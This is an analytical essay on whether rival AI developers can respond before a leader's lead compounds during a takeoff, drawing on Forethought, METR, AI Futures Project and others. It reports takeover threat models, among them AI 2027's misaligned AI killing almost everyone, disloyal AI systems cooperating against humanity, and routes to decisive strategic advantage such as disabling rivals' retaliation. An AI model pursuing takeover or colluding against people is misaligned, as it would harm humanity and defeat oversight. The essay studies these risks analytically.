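# Mobilization Time and Takeoff Time: Can Rivals Respond Before an AI Leader's Advantage Compounds?

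## Why the balance-of-power argument depends on timing

Balance-of-power optimism is the view that competition among several AI powers will keep any one of them, or any one AI system, from dominating. The powers may be states, such as the United States and China, or rival companies in one country. The leader is whichever developer, state or bloc has the most capable AI, and a follower is any rival behind it. If the leader pulls far ahead or starts to threaten others, optimists expect the followers to put more resources into AI and restore the balance.

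Whether rivals can counter an AI leader depends on how long their response takes and how long they have. AI may leave them less time than earlier technologies did, because AI systems that do AI research could help the leader build better ones. Takeoff time is the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far surpassing human experts.

### The case for balance

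In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, criticised AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published three months earlier. In one of its endings, a superhuman AI that humans wrongly trust takes over and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objected that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's capabilities stay roughly the same. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters. He guessed that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease 4-fold, instant warnings to infected people 3-fold, and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold. This gives a combined 18-fold reduction, enough to stop any airborne disease that exists today.

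He reasoned similarly about hacking and persuasion. Software developers could use a powerful bug-finding AI to fix their code before releasing it. A politician facing a superhuman persuader could consult a loyal AI only slightly weaker than the persuader. Such defences need not be perfect, since a high chance of partial failure might be enough to deter an attack.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made a more economic argument in a guest passage of *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's reading guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He argued that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the technology makes up for the group's size. The group will usually sell or lease its technology, he wrote, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. War is an exception, but even then he expected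 coalitions to share technology until at most a handful of factions remained. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

That figure is out of date. By the same arithmetic, a team with a hundred billion dollars needs only a hundredfold jump, and a superpower that already has a large share of the world's economy needs far less. Christiano's argument is strong against the idea of a small laboratory taking over the world, but much weaker when the leader is a large state or one of the richest companies.

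The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the leader would find one decisive idea. Grace quotes him recalling that, in his nine years as an AI researcher, no choice of overall design made a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices, and getting many details right mattered more. If AI progress still works like that, a leader cannot easily jump ahead on a single secret. But Hanson's experience ended around 1994, so it is weak evidence about modern AI.

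In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that any threshold of capability will bring sudden impacts. Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from building products and getting them adopted, and he sees a big gap between models and useful products. A course page at Aalborg University summarises their forecast as impacts that unfold over decades. Slow impacts do not by themselves imply that rivals will check one another. But if the forecast is right, a leader with a better model would need years to turn it into economic or military power, which would give followers time to respond. Slow adoption would also delay the followers' own defences.

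AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* paraphrases, then disputes, the optimistic view that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution. On this view, growth will be continuous, and trade and theft will spread it among many projects. Some rival will always be only slightly weaker than the frontrunner, and coalitions will make up the difference.

### Latent and mobilized capacity

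Comparisons of this kind set the leader against all the resources of the rest of the world, much of which are being used for other things. Latent capacity is the chips, money, power, factories and talent that an actor could turn to frontier AI but has not. Mobilized capacity is what the actor already uses for frontier AI.

A town with forty volunteer firefighters has almost no mobilized capacity at three in the morning, because the volunteers are asleep. Someone has to see the smoke and sound the alarm, and the crew has to reach the house with a working engine. Forty volunteers can easily put out a kitchen fire, but they may be too late to save the house if they arrive after the roof has burned.

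In AI, the most important resource of this kind is compute. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, use the word for the processing power and hardware needed to develop and run AI systems. Developers use some of it to run experiments and train new models (research compute) and some to run finished models for users (inference compute). A follower that uses its chips for inference therefore has latent research compute, but to use it, the follower must take chips away from paying customers. A follower without enough chips has to buy or build them, which usually takes longer.

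Followers need methods as well as machines. They can get a leader's methods and capabilities through publication, hiring, leaks, theft or training on the outputs of the leader's models. These forms of diffusion all take some time.

Buterin's defences are latent in the same sense. For example, most of the world's buildings do not yet have virus sensors. Buterin accepts that some of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly today, and that his arguments become stronger the longer powerful AI takes to arrive. In his software example, an attacker who alone has a superintelligent bug finder will find many bugs, and the defender becomes safe only after getting and using a comparable tool. He says that defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead", so his optimism depends on followers keeping up.

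### The timing inequality

For a follower's latent capacity to restore a balance, the following must hold:

**time to notice + time to decide + time to scale up < response window**

The sum on the left is the mobilization time. It runs from the leader's advance to when the follower's added capacity is working. The response window also starts at the leader's advance, and it ends when the follower can no longer restore a balance, whatever it adds afterwards.

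*Time to notice* is the delay before the follower recognises an important change. If the leader keeps its best systems for internal use, outsiders may see little. In Grace's summary, Bostrom thought that governments could easily monitor very large projects but might struggle to trace small ones whose founders planned for secrecy from the start. He also thought that political reasons might keep authorities from seeing what was happening.

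*Time to decide* covers the argument over what to do and who will pay. A company may have to give up revenue from existing products, and a government may need several ministries to agree or a legislature to approve funding.

*Time to scale up* ends when the new capacity starts doing useful work. Signing a contract for a data centre does not end it, and neither does finishing a building that has no electricity.

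The *response window* depends partly on takeoff time, but it could close before the takeoff is over, for example if the leader gained the means to disable its rivals' data centres. It could also stay open afterwards if the leader had excellent designs for weapons and robots but still had to build the factories to make them. A follower that starts further behind will generally have less time to respond.

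Two measures describe how far behind a follower is. Lag is the number of months since the leader reached the follower's current capability. Catch-up time is the number of months the follower would need to reach the leader's current capability if the leader stopped advancing. The two can differ a lot. A follower that can copy the leader may cover in three months what took the leader nine, while one short of chips may need longer than the leader did.

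Invented figures show how the inequality works. Suppose a follower needs one month to notice and two to decide. Moving chips from customers to research takes another three months, and building a large data centre takes 24. The mobilization time is six months for the chips and 27 for the data centre. If the response window is a year, only the chips are ready in time. If it is four months, neither is. Even with a year, the response succeeds only if the reassigned chips are enough to matter.

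As the example shows, mobilization time varies by follower and by kind of response, and its stages can overlap. A state that builds spare power stations years in advance has done part of the scaling up before there is anything to notice, and a company with an agreed emergency plan has already done most of its deciding. The leader can lengthen a follower's mobilization time through secrecy or sabotage. A follower can also lengthen the window if reassigned chips slow the growth of the leader's advantage, which may give slower responses time to arrive. In practice every term is an uncertain range, so the useful question is how likely the sum is to be smaller than the window.

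### Takeoff speed and the gap between projects

People were comparing durations before the current competition over AI. In 2014 Bostrom asked whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. As Grace summarises it, his answer began with the gap between the leading project and the next. A faster takeoff widens the capability gap, while the spread of ideas tends to narrow it. In the historical technology races Bostrom examined, the nearest rival was typically a few months to a few years behind.

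AI Impacts, a research group, gives durations for his three classes of takeoff: minutes to days for a fast one, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. If projects are months to years apart, these durations suggest that a fast takeoff would end before the second project began its own, while a slow one would leave time for several projects to take off at once. Either could happen in a moderate takeoff.

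Bostrom saw that overlapping takeoffs do not guarantee a balance of power. If progress speeds up along the way, a project that starts just behind may still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. Buterin made a similar point on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that the ratios of power between AIs stay the same if they all grow exponentially, but that with faster growth, the ratio between a slight leader and its rivals keeps increasing.

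A stable lag between an AI leader and a follower can hide a growing difference in power. Suppose the leader's capability, on some scale, starts at 1 and doubles in the first six months of a takeoff, doubles again in the next three, and then doubles every month for three months. The follower takes the same path three months later. After six months the leader is at 2 and the follower at about 1.4, so the leader is 1.4 times as capable. After twelve months the leader is at 32 and the follower at 4, so the leader is eight times as capable, although the lag is still three months.

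Bostrom's basic comparison is between the length of a takeoff and the gap between projects already under way. A follower that reacts by adding chips and people changes that gap. The three terms on the left of the inequality measure how long the follower needs to react.

In 2018, Christiano proposed a different definition of takeoff speed, which AI Impacts reproduces. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve growth of about 19 per cent a year for four years, far above anything the world economy has sustained. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI has already transformed the economy before the most dramatic growth begins.

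That would help followers, who would have several years of obvious warning and probably large AI revenues to pay for a response. But Christiano's test measures world output, and a leader's advantage in research or cyberattack could grow for some time before it showed up in economic statistics. A takeoff can therefore be slow by his definition and still leave a particular follower too little time to respond.

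### How agreement about the present leaves room for disagreement

Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. They treat how fast AI gains capability and how fast it transforms society as separate sources of disagreement. Both speeds affect how long rivals have to respond, and counting today's chips and models does not establish either one.

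*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls one end of the debate the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect that once AI does most AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. The paper cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. *AI 2027*, the scenario that Buterin criticised, puts the leading company's rivals three to nine months behind. On Aschenbrenner's view, rivals that close today could still be unable to check the leader later.

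In their replies to Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies takeoff speeds, disagreed about whether rivals could withstand a six-month lead. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo agreed that a rival with a friendly AI could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack and deploy them quickly enough. But he thought a six-month lead was probably too big, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy the defenders had missed or sabotage their preparations. He said he would be more hopeful if several US companies stayed within three months of the frontier during the intelligence explosion. Davidson replied that a six-month delay "seems fine", because rolling out broad physical infrastructure, and an AI takeover itself, would take years.

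Kokotajlo and Davidson were discussing the same six months. Kokotajlo thought the window for rivals to respond could close while the contest still depended mostly on thinking and computing, whereas Davidson expected it to stay open until the leader had built a great deal in the physical world. Neither position follows from the present distribution of chips.

They also disagreed about whether the AIs would be loyal. Kokotajlo doubted that any of the competing companies would have an AI that was truly loyal to people, and Lukas Finnveden, another participant, warned that several disloyal systems might cooperate against humanity. A rival that responds in time may still be no check on the leader if it cannot control its own AI. Balance-of-power optimism therefore requires the inequality to hold, but the inequality is enough only if the followers' systems serve the followers.

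Davidson took Buterin's argument as a reason to oppose merging AI development into a single project, since a second project would still have time to act as a check. Someone who expects rivals to have only months to respond has less reason to count on that second project. According to a RAND report on economic competition over AI, governments may overreact to leads that would have faded anyway, or underestimate the conditions that make an early lead last.

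## How quickly AI research done by AI could widen a lead

The shortest estimates of takeoff time depend on AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems.

### The software feedback loop

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain how this could happen in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They use "software" to mean everything that makes AI better except raw computing power, including algorithms, training data and the surrounding code that lets a model work as an agent.

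The loop starts when a company has AI that can do all the work of its human AI researchers. The company runs many copies of this AI on chips it already has, and the copies design experiments, write code and train models. If they find a change that halves the computing a model needs for a given task, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. The larger workforce then looks for more improvements, and each one it finds lets the company run more researchers.

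This loop does not have to wait for a new building, power line or chip factory. If a rival responds by ordering a data centre, the leader may complete the loop many times before the data centre is finished. Eth and Davidson warn that rapid software progress would soon make measures based on computing power, such as chip counts, outdated, so outsiders would have to follow a company's research and its most powerful internal systems.

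Diminishing returns slow the loop. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the one before. Progress speeds up only if the automated workforce grows faster than the work each doubling requires.

### When each doubling comes faster than the last

Eth and Davidson describe this race with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much useful AI work. Cumulative research input is all the research work done so far. If r is 1, doubling that total doubles the software, and if r is 2, it quadruples it.

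It follows from this definition that software doubles each time cumulative research grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling multiplies the total by the same factor again, so it needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it. But when AI does the research, the amount of research labour grows in proportion to the software. After one doubling, twice as much labour is at work on the same chips. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research, done twice as fast:

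**time for next doubling ÷ time for last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)**

If r is 1.2, the exponent is about −0.17 and each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before. If r is 0.8, the exponent is 0.25 and each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long.

Suppose the first doubling takes one month. With r at 1.2, the tenth doubling takes 11 days, and all ten take a little over six months and improve the software about a thousandfold. If r stayed at 1.2, the formula would give infinitely good software after about nine months, so r must eventually fall. With r at 0.8, the tenth doubling takes almost five months and all ten take about two years.

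The table adds a follower with the same chips that starts the same loop three months after the leader.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.19 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Leader's software after 3 months (start = 1) | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Leader's software after 6 months | 21 | 64 | 590 |
| Leader's advantage over the follower at 3 months | 6 times | 8 times | 11 times |
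| Leader's advantage over the follower at 6 months | 3.4 times | 8 times | 55 times |

At three months the columns look similar, and an outsider would struggle to tell which case the leader was in. At six months the leader is 55 times ahead in one case and only 3.4 times ahead in another, although the lag is the same. A constant lag can therefore hide a growing advantage only when r is above 1. If r is below 1, the follower gains ground by taking the same path, and it is in most danger at the beginning, when the leader has automated its research and the follower has not.

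Eth and Davidson estimated whether r is above or below 1 by comparing the past growth of software with the growth of the research effort behind it, which they approximated by the number of human researchers. One analysis of language models found that the efficiency of training them doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. Another found that the cost efficiency of running them doubled about every 3.6 months, though this partly reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson chose a doubling time of about six months, which means r is above 1 if cumulative research took longer than that to double. They concluded that software had probably grown faster than research effort.

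That conclusion depends on language models continuing to improve as they have. In computer science more broadly, almost half the classes of algorithm in one analysis saw basically no efficiency gains over several decades. Companies also gave their human researchers many more chips over the period the calculation covers, so some of the progress attributed to them may have come from the chips.

### Forethought's simulation

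Davidson and Houlden later simulated the loop in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour with the same chips.

The results depend mainly on three parameters. One is the initial speed-up, or how much faster software improves once AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden put it between 2 and 32 times the recent pace, with a median of 8. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so the median implies a first doubling in about 11 days. The one-month doubling in the table above is therefore a fairly cautious case.

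Another parameter is r, which they put between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The last is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which they put at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. They estimate that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning, and then guess how much further it could go. They call this the largest uncertainty in the model.

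Their formula for the ratio between doublings is 2^(p(1/r − 1)). The extra term, p, reflects how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel and share a fixed stock of chips. Setting p to 1 gives the simpler formula above. A smaller p brings the ratio closer to 1, so progress speeds up or slows down more gradually. The simulation also lowers r after every doubling, until r reaches zero at the limit.

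Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. They measured the results in years of recent AI progress, counting gains from both chips and software. They found about a 60 per cent chance that three or more years of progress would occur within one year, and about a 40 per cent chance that this much would occur within four months. The chance of ten or more years of progress within one year was about 20 per cent. For comparison, GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, came three years before ChatGPT.

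If the leader made three years of progress in four months, a follower that needed six months to notice, decide and reassign its chips would not have finished by the time the leader had. But Davidson and Houlden say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". The chance that progress accelerates at all, also about 60 per cent, comes almost directly from the range they chose for r, because about 58 per cent of that range lies above 1 on the logarithmic scale they used. They also assume that nobody pauses to check the AI's work, assess its safety or take legal advice, but they leave out any new chips the leader might add, which would speed up its progress.

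### Whether a shortage of chips would slow the researchers

Automated researchers need chips to run experiments. If research labour grows 900-fold and the hardware stays the same, each researcher has about a nine-hundredth of the previous share. According to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who also wrote in 2025, doubt that an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of progress in algorithms. In the table above, the leader makes a tenfold gain in about three months when r is 1.2. If the loop stopped there, a follower three months behind would soon reach the same ceiling, and having more chips would again be the main way to get ahead.

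The speed of AI research done by AI depends heavily on how well labour can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Davidson and Houlden set it to 1, which means extra labour always helps, but by less and less. For example, if labour and chips matter equally, 900 times the labour with the same chips gives only 30 times the research input, the square root of 900. If the elasticity is below 1, research has a maximum speed that no amount of labour can raise, because the researchers have to wait for chips.

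Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing that each experiment needs. If a test model takes half as much computing to train, the same chips can run twice as many tests. Another objection is that training each new generation of AI can take months. They answer similarly that a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the training. Their reply about experiments is more convincing for small ones than for large ones. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) acknowledges that some algorithms may show their advantage only at a very large scale. A company that could not increase its computing might never discover them.

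The *AI 2027* team's interviews with AI researchers offer the reply some support. The researchers thought that with a tenth of the computing power they would progress 40 per cent more slowly, so they expected to make up for much of the loss. But these were guesses, and full automation would cut computing power per researcher much further, by roughly 900-fold.

In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it extensive access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck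 that would stop it from continuing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires a much larger boost to research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that capabilities depend on both software and training compute, so software progress would have to more than double to double the overall pace by itself. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it, she uses a range of 2 to 3 times for software. If labour and experiments matter equally, the boost to labour must be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. She raises her estimate to about 10 because the easier improvements have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally put their own boost at about 12. If such gains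 keep compounding, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Davidson thinks the Anthropic findings count against the most extreme version of the bottleneck objection, in which extra labour barely helps unless computing also grows faster. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of chips would cap progress at several times today's pace. His inference from the findings depends on Anthropic not having sped up the growth of its other resources. METR did not find that faster growth in training compute explained much of the acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers the compute used for experiments a likely cause. If Tadepalli is right, the findings are much weaker evidence of what AI researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

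### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, models the leader's growing supply of chips as well as its software. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses several milestones to mark the stages of a takeoff. One is the Automated Coder, which can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. Another is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and so makes all human AI researchers obsolete.

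The later milestones concern general ability. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human specialists at almost every kind of mental work. Artificial superintelligence exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional.

The December 2025 model, run with the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the chance of getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence at 26 per cent in less than a year and 43 per cent in less than three. Lifland raised these figures to 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He thought a year might be long enough for those effects to matter.

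The software loop is weaker in this model than in Forethought's. Improvements in research taste alone make each doubling of AI's boost to research come faster than the last in only 38 per cent of simulations. In the median case, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the one before, about the same as when r is 0.8. The forecasters estimated how quickly AI gains research taste from how quickly it has passed through the human range on other skills, whereas Forethought extrapolated gains in efficiency. Growing compute can still get the leader to superintelligence when the software loop slows down, which helps explain why Lifland's three-year figure is so much higher than his one-year figure.

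The scenario *AI 2027* depicted a takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

Over the following months the group moved its expected dates earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An earlier start does not necessarily mean a shorter takeoff. In August the AI Futures Project made very fast takeoffs less likely in its model by including the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software. The group's forecasts also assume development as fast as is technically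 feasible, so any deliberate slowdown would add time.

The Anthropic findings then surprised the forecasters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, that outcome had less than a 4 per cent chance under even the most aggressive version of their model. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

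Tadepalli objects that this forecast takes the step from one milestone to the other for granted. AI that excels at AI research might still need data from other fields before it could match the top experts there, and Anthropic's findings do not bear on how long that would take. A leader delayed at this point would have superb AI researchers but no comparable advantage in, say, weapons design. Davidson is also less confident than the AI Futures Project. He considers the new evidence a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion and thinks it "could still go either way".

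### What OpenAI's pretraining record shows

Later in November, OpenAI released another kind of evidence, its internal record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how poorly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed pretraining loss as a basis for shared safety standards.

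In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed for METR the record of pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code. They fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

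According to OpenAI's figures, listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A fall of that size would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

OpenAI's base models began to improve much faster, but the cause is unclear from the record. An anonymous commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't require a feedback loop. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use chips it had not yet used for larger training runs. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition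 together.

The earlier data fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Any recovery after such a stall would look dramatic. He also relays Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement, although Mowshowitz doubts it. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, so he does not seem to have thought the 2026 improvement was that avalanche.

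Loss also leaves out much of what makes recent models capable. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. The slow fall in loss before 2026 therefore understates how fast OpenAI's models were improving, and the sevenfold figure does not show that AI progress accelerated sevenfold.

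Estimating r from such a record would also require knowing how much research labour and experiment compute went into each model. Later data could help separate the two explanations. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fall in loss should slow once the backlog is gone. If research done by AI is driving it, the fall should continue and outpace what growth in chips can explain. Either process widens the leader's advantage while it lasts, so a follower cannot safely wait long for the answer.

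### Takeoff times and their milestones

The estimates below start and finish at different points, so the shortest may not describe the fastest takeoff. Forethought's estimates start when AI already does all AI research, later than the estimates that start with an Automated Coder. They end after a given amount of progress, which may or may not be enough for superintelligence. The last row gives the chance of reaching a milestone by a certain date, and part of the time until then would pass before AI research was fully automated.

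| Source | Start | End | Takeoff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* scenario, as Lifland and Kokotajlo describe it | Full coding automation | Superintelligence | About 1 year; about 1.5 years at 65% of the scenario's pace |
| Forethought, August 2025 | AI that fully automates AI research | 3 or more years of AI progress at recent rates | About 60% chance within 1 year; about 40% within 4 months |
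| Forethought, August 2025 | AI that fully automates AI research | 10 or more years of AI progress at recent rates | About 20% chance within 1 year |
| Lifland's adjusted forecast in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Artificial superintelligence | 30% chance in under 1 year; 60% in under 3 years |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Date of the forecast | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028, or within about 14 months |

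## When a temporary lead becomes one that rivals cannot close

The response window closes when the lead becomes lasting. This may happen after the leader's model becomes superhuman, because the leader still has to turn its capability into power over others.

### From capability to power

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe AI capability as a series of levels. People who want their country to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work, seem to assume that reaching some level gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage over everyone below it, even a rival one level down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the leader may need to be much further ahead, for example at level 30 when its rivals are at level 15. If so, a lead of a few months would be decisive only if AI advanced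 many levels in those months of takeoff.

Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies, doubt that AI will quickly bring military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. Slow progress in robotics would limit how quickly a leader could manufacture them. Against a nuclear power, the leader would also need a way around the threat of retaliation.

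A cyberattack might give the leader a decisive advantage sooner. Amadori and colleagues list several routes to such an advantage, including cyberwarfare that could completely disable a rival's means of retaliation, and they quote Aschenbrenner's expectation that superintelligence would prevail even against nuclear deterrents. Such an attack would need few new factories, so it could end rivals' chance to respond during the takeoff itself. Nobody has built these weapons, so these expectations do not show how likely that outcome is.

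Followers can also extend the time they have to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state facing imminent domination might sabotage or even bomb the leader's data centres, and that AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models. They add that a very fast takeoff makes the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case no human group would have the advantage.

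### Kokotajlo's argument about gradual takeoffs

Kokotajlo argued in 2019, in the post that AI Impacts republished, that even a gradual takeoff could give one group a decisive strategic advantage. He meant a takeoff something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He improved the argument in January 2021 in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

He reasoned that a 30-year technological lead was probably not enough to dominate everyone else for much of history, but plausibly has been since the Industrial Revolution. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead should shrink in proportion, to between three years and about four months. Technology companies fairly often have leads of that size.

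Kokotajlo attributed the fact that no country dominated the world during the Industrial Revolution to leaks, because spies and imitators had decades to work and a whole economy to copy from. In an AI takeoff, one company could hoard its ideas and would have to keep them secret for only a few years.

The review also corrects Kokotajlo for confusing a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. Suppose the world discovers 10 important ideas a year and the leader has 30 that nobody else knows. Its rivals need three years to discover as many. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, they need less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would then need 300 ideas that nobody else knows, as many as the world used to discover in 30 years.

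Whether a temporary lead becomes one that rivals cannot close depends on how much of the world's progress is the leader's own. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its lead in time stays fixed, as in the earlier example of a follower three months behind. But if 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, rivals get those ideas too. The leader's advantage in ideas then grows only slightly, and its lead in time shrinks sharply.

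The correction makes the argument much weaker if many companies and universities contribute to progress. Kokotajlo told a commenter that it led to "something close to the opposite conclusion" when a takeoff is widely distributed. He still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. Such concentration is easier to imagine when AI does the AI research, since the leader's own systems would make the discoveries on its own chips.

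The size of the leader also matters. Christiano, who doubted that a company could do this, agreed that a major world power might pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight a government if it could take the government over through AI-aided lobbying and activism.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also separates lag from catch-up time, using a model of one leader and one follower. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and diffusion from the leader. Diffusion determines its catch-up time. In the model, the follower can still catch up after the leader reaches the final milestone, because it keeps advancing.

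### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A company that keeps its inventions to itself also forgoes sales income, while a rival that sells its inventions can spend the proceeds on chips and staff. But selling limits how far a leader can pull ahead, because its customers gain from the trade too. Suppose the leader and the rest of the world split the gains equally. While the leader is small, its half of the gains can double its size every year. Once it is as large as everyone else combined, both sides grow at the same rate and the leader stops pulling ahead.

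In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asked whether the leading country could become more than 99 per cent of the world economy through growth alone, without military action. It could not if every country kept growing exponentially at the same rate.

AGI could change this, since a country could use its output to make more chips and robots, which would do more work and produce still more output. Davidson models an economy whose growth rate rises in proportion to its size:

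**Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k·Y₀·t)**

Y₀ is initial output, t is time and k sets the overall pace. If a leader starts with 60 per cent of world output and a rival bloc with 40 per cent, the leader's share reaches 67 per cent when its output has doubled and the rival's has grown by half. When the leader's output has grown tenfold, its share is 86 per cent. When it has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98 per cent, and the rival's output has not quite tripled. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

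In this model, the larger economy wins, and countries that trade with one another count as one economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can safely stop trading. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

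Every country depends on imports, especially for advanced chips, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson imagines that doing so might temporarily reduce every country's output to a third of its previous level. But if the economy later doubled every year or even every week, the leader would soon recover the loss. It could also cut off trade gradually.

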